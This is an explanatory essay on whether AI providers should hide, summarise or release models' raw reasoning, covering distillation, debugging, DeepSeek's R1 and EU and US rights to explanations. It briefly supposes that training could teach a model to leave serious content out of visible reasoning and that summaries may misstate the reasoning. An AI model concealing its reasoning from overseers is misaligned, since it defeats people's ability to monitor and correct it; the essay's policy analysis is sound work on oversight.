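With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic hid only the passages that raised safety concerns, but the software that identifies such passages will sometimes be wrong. OpenAI lets anyone who downloads gpt-oss read the model's raw reasoning. It evidently trusts developers to handle unfiltered text from a model of that ability, though a more capable model might write something more dangerous.

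Raw reasoning can be hard to read. In a passage that Panfilov and colleagues recovered, GPT-5.5 plans changes to a web page and writes, "Need maybe not need." Ronacher regrets that companies hide reasoning, but accepts that its length and confusion are probably good reasons to separate it from what users normally see. Those are reasons to put it elsewhere on the screen, where users who want to read it could still open it.

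These risks mostly concern the end user. The legal software firm already knows its own system prompt and has the shop owner's lease. It could read the raw reasoning to fix its assistant without showing it to the shop owner. The provider might still object that the reasoning could reveal instructions the provider had added, but it could remove those passages or publish the instructions.

### The case for access

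People who want access to the reasoning make four main arguments, and each needs a different amount of text.

Debugging is the most practical reason to show reasoning. Developers who protested against Google's change in 2025 had used raw reasoning to find where models had misunderstood their prompts. *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process* (2025) says that visible steps can also show users when a model is on the wrong track, and that OpenAI's summaries were sometimes wrong. Developers need the text while they can still use it, and a summary may leave out the unusual detail that explains the failure.

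Access to reasoning can also help someone contest a decision. Suppose a landlord uses an AI system to screen tenants, and it recommends rejecting the shop owner. If she can see in its reasoning that it counted a 2019 eviction against her, she can show that the person evicted was someone else with the same name. A summary that mentions "concerns about rental history" would not tell her what to correct. But her nationality could have affected the recommendation even if the reasoning doesn't mention it, so reading the reasoning wouldn't rule out bias.

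Independent researchers need the reasoning text to check companies' claims about it. Soon after the release of OpenAI's o1, users who asked about its reasoning reported warnings that they could lose access. PC Gamer's *'Please halt this activity'* reports that Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, got a warning for telling the model *not* to discuss its "reasoning trace". A filter that broad would discourage harmless research. These reports are from 2024, so they don't show how OpenAI treats researchers now.

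The fourth argument is that customers know much less than the provider. O'Shei objects that users pay for reasoning tokens they can't see. Payment alone is a weak basis for a right to read them, since a client who pays a lawyer by the hour doesn't normally receive every rough note. A stronger objection is that the provider writes the summary, counts the tokens and decides how much to explain about either, and the customer can't check any of it.

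Some critics mainly want providers to be more honest about their reasons. Sean Goedecke, who writes about software, sees nothing necessarily wrong with secret reasoning. He objects that OpenAI describes its newer Responses API as "faster, more flexible and easier" when, in his view, it works around a problem that secret reasoning created. OpenAI could answer that criticism with a plainer explanation, without releasing any reasoning.

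### DeepSeek's open reasoning

DeepSeek's decision to release R1 with readable reasoning provides a real example against which to compare these arguments, though an imperfect one.

DeepSeek's use of selected reasoning data to pass R1's abilities on to smaller models supports the claim that reasoning is useful for training other models. But DeepSeek had less to lose than OpenAI by showing R1's reasoning, since it was already letting people download the model. Its choice doesn't show that a company that earns its money by selling exclusive access could do the same without harm.

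OpenAI's secrecy may have slowed DeepSeek down, but it didn't prevent DeepSeek from producing a reasoning model quickly. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI launched o1 and began hiding its reasoning. The US agencies say that DeepSeek trained R1 with the help of outputs from American models, but even if they are right, DeepSeek did so without o1's raw reasoning on display.

DeepSeek released R1 with long, messy reasoning, so the prospect of public display had not led the company to tidy it. This is only weak evidence against the worry about training pressure, because readers can't tell from untidy text whether training has taught a model to leave out something more serious.

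Many AI researchers preferred DeepSeek's approach, and in February 2025, within weeks of R1's release, OpenAI began showing more of o3-mini's reasoning. The timing suggests that competition can push companies toward openness, but by 2026 concern about distillation was pushing them toward withholding reasoning.

### Options between a summary and full display

A provider could release the reasoning for a request several months later. The delay would probably make the reasoning less valuable to rivals. According to Anthropic, when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, presumably because the newest model was worth the most. Late access could still help someone contest an old decision or check a summary, but it would not help a developer stop an agent in time. Dangerous material could also be just as dangerous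 after the delay.

**Access for vetted researchers.** Toner suggests that independent auditors could examine sensitive information at a company's offices under a confidentiality agreement. She doesn't specifically discuss raw reasoning, but the approach would suit it. Auditors could check summaries against the originals without releasing any reasoning that a rival could train on. The vetting would have to be strict, because Anthropic says distillers most often exploited educational accounts, security research programs and startup organizations.

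Redwood's review gives some idea of how this could work. OpenAI let Redwood read a draft of its disclosure and added answers to Redwood's most important questions. But Redwood says even the revised disclosure would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of cherry-picking its evidence. Auditors would need to pick their own samples, which OpenAI's arrangement with Redwood did not provide for.

**Raw text only for the paying customer.** The legal software firm could receive the reasoning and agree not to show it to users or train on it. This would solve most of the problems with confidential instructions and confused users. It would do less to prevent distillation, because distillers are often paying customers too. A provider could limit access to companies whose identity it has checked, as Anthropic did when it offered raw reasoning through its sales staff for a time. Small developers would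 probably find it harder to qualify.

**Rewritten reasoning.** A provider could also show a full-length version of the reasoning that is less useful for training. Ma and colleagues used a language model to rewrite reasoning while keeping the answers correct and the text coherent. This reduced the accuracy of student models by up to 61.3%. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) has a similar aim. An imitator who knows about the rewriting might reverse part of its effect, so tests with ordinary student models may overstate the protection.

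Rewriting also raises the same fidelity problem as summaries. If a model misread the lease, a developer needs to see that mistake, and a rewrite that improves the reasoning could remove it. Ma and colleagues tested a use of rewriting that avoids some of this difficulty, adding a hidden signature to the reasoning. A provider could later detect the signature in a model trained on that reasoning, with almost no false alarms. The provider could then prove the copying, but it would still need a way to stop a foreign company from using the copy.

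### When a premise justifies a summary, and when it justifies nothing

Some of the arguments for hiding raw reasoning would still let a provider show a summary. Others, if true, would support showing nothing.

| Premise | Does it justify replacing raw text with a summary? | Does it justify showing nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| Imitators learn more from raw reasoning than from summaries | Yes, if the difference is large; OpenAI's results are mixed | No |
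| Summaries also help imitators substantially | No | Possibly, at least for suspected distillers |
| Visible reasoning would lead companies to train it for appearance | Yes, because they can improve the summary and leave the reasoning alone | No |
| Raw reasoning is long and confusing | Yes, as the usual display | No |
| The text would reveal a developer's secrets to users | Yes, if the summary leaves them out | Only if the summary can't be kept free of them |
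| A passage contains dangerous instructions | Yes, if the summary omits the danger | Yes, for that passage |

A provider that withholds even summaries to prevent distillation would need to justify this by showing that summaries add much to what an imitator can learn from the answers. It could test this by training one student model on answers alone and another on answers with summaries. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published that comparison, but the comparison is worth running because OpenAI found that the student trained with summaries sometimes beat the one trained with raw reasoning.

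Inaccurate summaries could be another reason to show nothing. If an audit found that summaries often contradicted the reasoning, users might be better off without them until the provider fixed the problem. Providers have not made this argument, perhaps because they would have to admit that their summaries mislead people.

Anthropic's newer models return no summary of their reasoning by default, partly for speed, but developers can still request one. Speed is a fair reason to leave summaries off by default, but not to refuse them to customers who are willing to wait.

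## What law and governance require providers to reveal

The EU's two main laws on the subject, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act, don't give users a general right to read a model's raw reasoning. They give people narrower rights that may cover part of it, and they let regulators demand much more than users can. Discussions of "transparency" often confuse four different claims.

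| Claim | Who can make it | Against whom | Main EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explanation of a decision | The person affected | The organization that made the decision | GDPR Articles 15 and 22; AI Act Article 86 |
| A copy of personal data | The person the data concerns | The organization that decides how and why to use the data | GDPR Article 15 |
| Technical information | A firm that uses a system or builds on a model | Its supplier | AI Act Articles 13, 25 and 53 |
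| Inspection | A regulator, or an auditor it appoints | The firm and its supplier | GDPR Article 58; AI Act Article 75a |

A person can get a good explanation without seeing any of the reasoning, and a regulator can read the reasoning without showing it to that person.

A right to an explanation would not help the shop owner much, because her lease assistant gives her advice but makes no decision about her. The right to a copy of her data is more useful. If she trades in the EU under her own name, the stored note about her overdue rent is her personal data, and she can ask the legal software firm for a copy and have it corrected. If a company owns the shop, a note about the company's rent generally falls outside the GDPR.

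### A refused loan

Suppose a bank in the EU refuses an application for a €10,000 loan in December 2026. The bank's program sent the application to a hosted model, which recommended refusal because of "unstable income", and an employee accepted the recommendation within a minute. The bank kept the application, its instructions to the model and the recommendation. Its only record of the model's reasoning is an encrypted block, and the provider, which stored nothing, holds the key.

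Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. A bank may still let a computer decide alone if, for example, the applicant has explicitly consented. The applicant can then give her own view, contest the result and demand that a person intervene.

The bank might argue that its employee made this decision. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar argument in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. An employee who accepts a recommendation in a minute seems to draw strongly on it. If the employee had spent an hour on the applicant's bank statements and felt free to disagree with the model, Article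 22 would probably not apply.

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers to automate high-stakes credit decisions without human review. Real review protects applicants from a model's mistakes, but it may also take the decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR and weaken their claim to an explanation under that law.

### What the bank has to explain

The leading judgment on such explanations is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found that she could not afford it. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it gave her indicated very good credit, the opposite of what it had told the phone company.

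The Court of Justice held that people in her position have a real right to an explanation. The company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to her data in a form she can understand, even if the system is complex. The Court said that neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

If the same argument applies to a language model, the bank could not meet its duty by printing out pages of raw reasoning. Lacking the key would not excuse it from explaining, either. A reasoning summary or an explanation the model wrote afterwards might be readable enough, but either could describe a procedure the model never followed.

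The judgment suggests a better method for credit profiling, where a court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. The bank can work this out without decrypting anything, for example by submitting the application 20 times as it stands and 20 times with a steady income, keeping everything else the same. If the model nearly always recommends refusal in the first set and approval in the second, the bank can tell her that her irregular income made the difference. The bank should run this test soon, because the provider may change or retire the model.

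The applicant can also ask for the personal data used in the decision. If the bank's file records three months without income when she was on paid maternity leave, she can correct the error even if no one finds out how the model used it.

These rights can be slow to enforce. An Austrian court ruled for the woman in the Dun & Bradstreet case in October 2019, and she was still trying to enforce that ruling when the Court of Justice gave its judgment in February 2025.

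### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR misses. It applies when an organization decides something "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a person makes the final decision. An affected person who believes the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

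BEUC, a federation of European consumer organizations, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the Dun & Bradstreet judgment should also guide how courts read Article 86 of the AI Act. It wants explanations detailed enough for people to spot possible breaches of the Act, such as biased data or missing human oversight, and complain to a regulator. This reading is sensible, but it is still only an interpretation. BEUC says the two laws use the same wording, but the GDPR refers to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and Article 86 to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role. A bank could argue that explaining a system's role requires less disclosure than explaining its logic.

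A more immediate problem for the credit applicant is that the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses affected.

| AI Act article | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | High-risk systems that the organizations using them can interpret, with instructions | December 2, 2027 for credit assessment; August 2, 2028 for systems in certain regulated products |
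| 50 | Telling people when they are dealing with AI, and marking AI-generated content | August 2, 2026; December 2, 2026 for marking by generators already on the market |
| 53 | Documentation of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
| 86 | Explanations of decisions based on high-risk systems | August 2, 2026, but see below |

The amendments didn't change the date Article 86 takes effect. But the article applies to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply to credit assessment until December 2027. A bank would therefore have a strong argument that it doesn't have to give anyone an Article 86 explanation before then.

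Some banks may avoid the duty for longer. Under the Digital Omnibus, a high-risk system that was on the market or in use before the new date is covered by the Act only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that starts using its loan system in 2027 and makes no significant design changes could fall outside the rules for years. Hosted models change often, so the exemption may depend largely on whether replacing the model counts as a significant design change, which the amendment does not specify.

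Article 50 already applies, but it concerns telling people when AI is involved, not how a system handles their instructions. The European Commission published guidelines on it in November 2026. In *Label Me This* (2026), the law firm Jones Walker points out that a label shows how content was made, not whether it is true or who stands behind it. A ChatGPT user can learn from an Article 50 notice that she is talking to an AI system, but not whether compaction has dropped her instructions.

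### Is an encrypted block personal data?

The applicant might ask the bank for a copy of everything it holds about her, including the encrypted block. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. Two older judgments of the Court of Justice suggest how this might apply to a model's reasoning:

- In *Nowak* (2017), an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data. "Her income fell after March and she may miss payments" is a similar kind of comment.
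- In *YS* (2014), the legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself personal data, although the facts about the applicant in it were. A passage in which the model works out what the bank's lending rules mean looks more like this.

So she has a good claim to the parts of the reasoning that describe or assess her, and a weaker one to the rest.

In September 2025, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, the Court held that data with names removed can be personal data for one organization and not for another, depending on whether each can realistically identify the people concerned. The bank's situation differs because it knows whose file contains the encrypted block but can't read what the block contains about that person. The bank could ask the provider to decrypt the block, however, which makes it hard to argue that it can't obtain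 the contents.

If the block is personal data, sending her a string of meaningless characters would not be enough. The Court of Justice has confirmed that the GDPR's requirement for intelligible information covers everything a person can request under Article 15. The bank would need the provider's help to produce a readable copy.

None of these judgments concerned encrypted reasoning or compaction items, so they don't settle the question. A court could find that reasoning about the applicant is her data but that the bank need not get it from the provider. The answer could also change under GDPR amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, which include a definition of personal data that depends more on who holds the information. The amendments were still under negotiation when the AI Act changes took effect in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into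 force, amending the AI Act*.

An encrypted compaction item raises the same question, and although people have a right to correct inaccurate personal data, a developer can't correct a record it can't read. If the item might contain the shop owner's old rent debt, the legal software firm's safest course would be to discard the item and build a new record from the original conversation. With Anthropic's readable summaries, the firm could look for the mistake first.

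Someone who uses ChatGPT or Claude directly has a simpler claim, because the provider normally decides how to use the data and must answer the request itself. If the provider has kept the reasoning, it also has the key to decrypt it, but it could still object that the text contains trade secrets.

### Trade secrets

A provider or bank can't refuse a request for an explanation just by calling the information secret. An Austrian law generally denied access to personal data when disclosure would endanger a trade secret. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

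This suits hidden reasoning fairly well. Distillation requires collecting reasoning in bulk, so a provider would risk almost nothing by showing one block to an authority in confidence, or by showing the applicant the three sentences about her income. The authority could reasonably withhold passages that reveal how the bank detects fraud.

The procedure protects the applicant only if someone can produce the text. If the bank has deleted the block or the provider has discarded the key, the authority has nothing to weigh. The GDPR does not require companies to keep personal data just in case someone asks for it.

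### What the bank can demand from the provider

Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract between the bank and any provider that processes personal data on its instructions. The contract must allow audits and oblige the provider to help the bank, as far as possible, answer requests from the people whose data is processed. The bank could cite this duty to help when it asks the provider to decrypt the applicant's block. The provider would probably reply that it can help in other ways, for example by confirming which model handled the request.

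Banks can demand more access from providers than most customers can. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, a bank's contract for technology that supports a critical or important function must give the bank and its supervisor rights of access, inspection and audit. Unlike the legal software firm, a bank that uses a hosted model for most of its lending could probably insist on these terms.

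The AI Act gives the bank general information about the model. Under Article 53, makers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, supply it to the EU's AI Office on request, and provide information to firms that build on their models. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), this information should give those firms a good understanding of what the model can and can't do. The bank might learn from it that the model handles irregular income badly, but it won't learn why the model rejected this applicant.

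From December 2027, Article 13 of the AI Act will require whoever makes a high-risk system, such as a loan system, to make it transparent enough for the organization using it to interpret the output. A bank that builds its own loan system on a hosted model is the maker, so it would owe this transparency to itself.

The more useful rule for such a bank is Article 25, as amended by the Digital Omnibus. It requires the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model used in it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply with the Act. Breaking this rule can lead to a fine. The bank could propose a clause requiring the provider to decrypt a block whenever a customer contests a decision. The provider might respond that test results and documentation are enough for compliance, and the amended text doesn't clearly support either position.

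### What a regulator can open

Data protection authorities are best placed to read the applicant's block. Article 58 of the GDPR lets them obtain personal data and any other information they need from the bank and from a provider working for it. An authority could take the block from the bank and order the provider to decrypt it. The authority's staff have a duty of professional secrecy. If the provider has no office in the EU, the order could be hard to enforce.

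Under the Digital Omnibus, the EU's AI Office gained strong powers in July 2026 to supervise AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and AI on very large online platforms. These powers don't cover this bank's system. The Office can order the companies it supervises to give it access to their systems, explain them and keep records. It can also inspect their premises in the EU, take copies and appoint independent auditors. A company that refuses can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

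The AI Office could use these powers to find out things that outsiders can't, such as how often ChatGPT's reasoning summaries contradict the raw text. But it may request information only to enforce a duty under the AI Act, and the Act does not specifically require reasoning summaries to be accurate. The Office may also use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so a user could not rely on these powers to get her own records.

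The table shows what each party could probably obtain in December 2026.

| Item | Applicant | Bank | Data protection authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her data in the application | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model's recommendation | Yes, as data about her | Yes | Yes |
| Why the bank refused her | Yes, if the decision counts as automated | Has to work it out by testing | Yes |
| Raw reasoning | Unsettled; at most the parts about her | Only if the provider agrees or the contract requires it | Yes, if the block and the key still exist |
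| General documentation of the model | No | Yes | Yes, if it needs it |

### The same refusal in the United States

An American applicant would get less access to her data but might get the lender's reasons sooner. Under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days to tell her it has refused a completed application. It must give the specific main reasons or tell her she can ask for them. It can't simply say she failed to reach a qualifying score. The rule applies whether a person or a machine made the decision, so she doesn't have to argue about what the employee did in that one minute.

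The lender has to find the true reasons, which is harder when the reasoning is hidden. "Unstable income" may be specific enough to satisfy the rule but still be wrong if the recommendation depended on the applicant's postcode. Repeated tests with changed data would help American and European lenders for the same reason.

California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decisions in 2025. Businesses that already use such technology have until January 1, 2027 to comply. The rules cover important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and lending, when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. People can ask for information about the technology's logic and how the business used its output, but businesses need not reveal trade secrets. This right is weaker than its EU counterpart because no authority automatically has to examine a claimed trade secret.

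The California rules may not help a loan applicant much, because the privacy law behind them exempts personal information subject to the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which covers much of the data banks collect about consumers. The rules are more likely to help someone who was refused a job or an apartment.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. It requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety frameworks, release a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. The companies may remove trade secrets from what they publish, but must keep the full versions for five years. The reports could show the public how a company manages catastrophic risks, but the law does not give users access to reasoning, summaries or stored context.

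Consumer protection law could also apply if a provider misleads its customers. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims and demand internal documents. If a provider advertised its summaries as a complete record of the model's reasoning, or billed for tokens the model never produced, the Commission could bring an ordinary deception case. A provider that says nothing about the accuracy of its summaries is harder to challenge. Customers can't sue under the federal law themselves, though many state laws let them sue if they have lost money.

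### Contracts and changed defaults

When users accept a provider's terms, they agree not to investigate how its system works internally. In 2025, OpenAI's terms of use forbade attempts to reverse engineer its services, discover their underlying components, or bypass its protective measures. Anthropic's commercial terms also forbade reverse engineering. These clauses cover attempts to extract hidden reasoning even if they don't mention reasoning. It is less clear that they cover a plain question such as "How did you decide that?", although some users of OpenAI's o1 received warnings in 2024 for questions that were only slightly more intrusive.

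The usual penalty is losing the account, which could force the legal software firm to shut down its product. The firm therefore has a strong reason not to recover the original text to check how accurate the summaries are. Independent researchers also risk losing their accounts unless the provider gives them permission.

These contracts bind only the parties to them. The loan applicant never accepted the provider's terms, so those terms can't take away her right to an explanation or to her data. OpenAI's terms also made an exception to their restriction on reverse engineering where the law prohibits such a restriction.

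Providers can change what customers see without asking them. Google could replace raw reasoning with summaries in AI Studio overnight, and Anthropic could stop returning summaries by default on new models. OpenAI's 2025 terms promised users 30 days' notice before the terms changed in ways that seriously disadvantaged them, but didn't promise notice of changes to product settings. A developer can often avoid a new default by staying on an older model until the provider retires it.

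The EU's Digital Content Directive gives consumers some protection when a company changes an ongoing digital service. If the change goes beyond what is needed to keep the service working as agreed, the contract must give a valid reason for it. The company must also tell consumers clearly and can't charge them extra. If the change makes the service noticeably worse for them, they must get advance notice and can usually cancel free of charge. A consumer who paid for a service mainly to read its reasoning could argue that replacing the reasoning with summaries made the service noticeably worse. This could let her cancel, but she could not make the provider restore the text. Businesses such as the legal software firm would have to negotiate similar terms themselves.

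### What the main proposals would let people do

| Proposal | What it would let someone do | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Test a new default before it takes effect | Warning of a security fix may help attackers |
| Readable compaction | Find a missing rule or a false fact | The record may contain hidden reasoning |
| Exportable logs | Show what the model received when it gave an answer | The logs may expose other people's data |
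| Graded access | Read the reasoning, if the user's firm qualifies | Small firms may not qualify, and some customers may pass the text to rivals |
| Independent auditors | Rely on published error rates for summaries | Audits cost money, and a provider that pays its auditor may influence it |

**Notice of changes** would be the easiest measure for providers to adopt. If Anthropic announced 30 days ahead that a model would stop returning summaries by default, the legal software firm could change one setting and its customers would see no difference. Providers could make urgent fixes without notice and explain them afterwards.

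Readable compaction would let the shop owner or the firm check whether the instruction "Never delete files without asking" was kept. Anthropic's records are readable, which suggests that this is practical. OpenAI could encrypt only the reasoning in its compaction item and leave the user's facts and instructions in plain text.

**Exportable logs** would help someone contest an old answer. A useful log would include the model's name, its settings, every instruction and memory note it received, its tool calls and a notice of any compaction. A developer can already save most of this, since their program sends the requests, but someone using a provider's own app gets only what the provider chooses to export. The log wouldn't need to include raw reasoning, which avoids most of the trade secret problem. It would still be sensitive. The shop owner's log might contain her landlord's bank details,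 and a firm that kept thousands of such logs would be an attractive target for thieves.

The Social Science Research Council proposed **graded access** in 2025. Businesses that use AI in critical work would get the full reasoning, researchers would get enough data to test it, and regulators would get decision processes they could audit. Ordinary users would get nothing new directly, but they might benefit through the GDPR. If the bank received readable reasoning and kept it in the applicant's file, she could ask for the parts about her, and the bank could no longer say it can't read them. A provider worried about its secrets might refuse the bank access for that reason.

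**Independent auditors** with access to the full record could check summaries against the reasoning, and token counts against the provider's internal records. The shop owner would learn how often summaries are wrong, but not whether the one she saw was. To protect privacy, auditors could work only on conversations that users had agreed to share, but people who agree may use the system differently from those who don't. The AI Office can now appoint auditors for the systems it supervises, so the choice of auditors and of the conversations they read need not be left to the provider.

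None of these proposals would quite solve the loan applicant's problem, which is that one company has the encrypted block and another has the key. A narrower rule could solve it by requiring companies that rely on hosted models for important decisions to keep each block for as long as the person affected can challenge the decision, and requiring providers to keep the key for the same period. An authority could then have a single block decrypted when someone complained.

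Storage would probably be cheap, since the block is only text, and the provider would not have to show customers the reasoning. The main drawback would be weaker privacy, because sensitive reasoning about people who never complain would stay recoverable for years. The rule should therefore also require companies to delete the blocks when the period ends.
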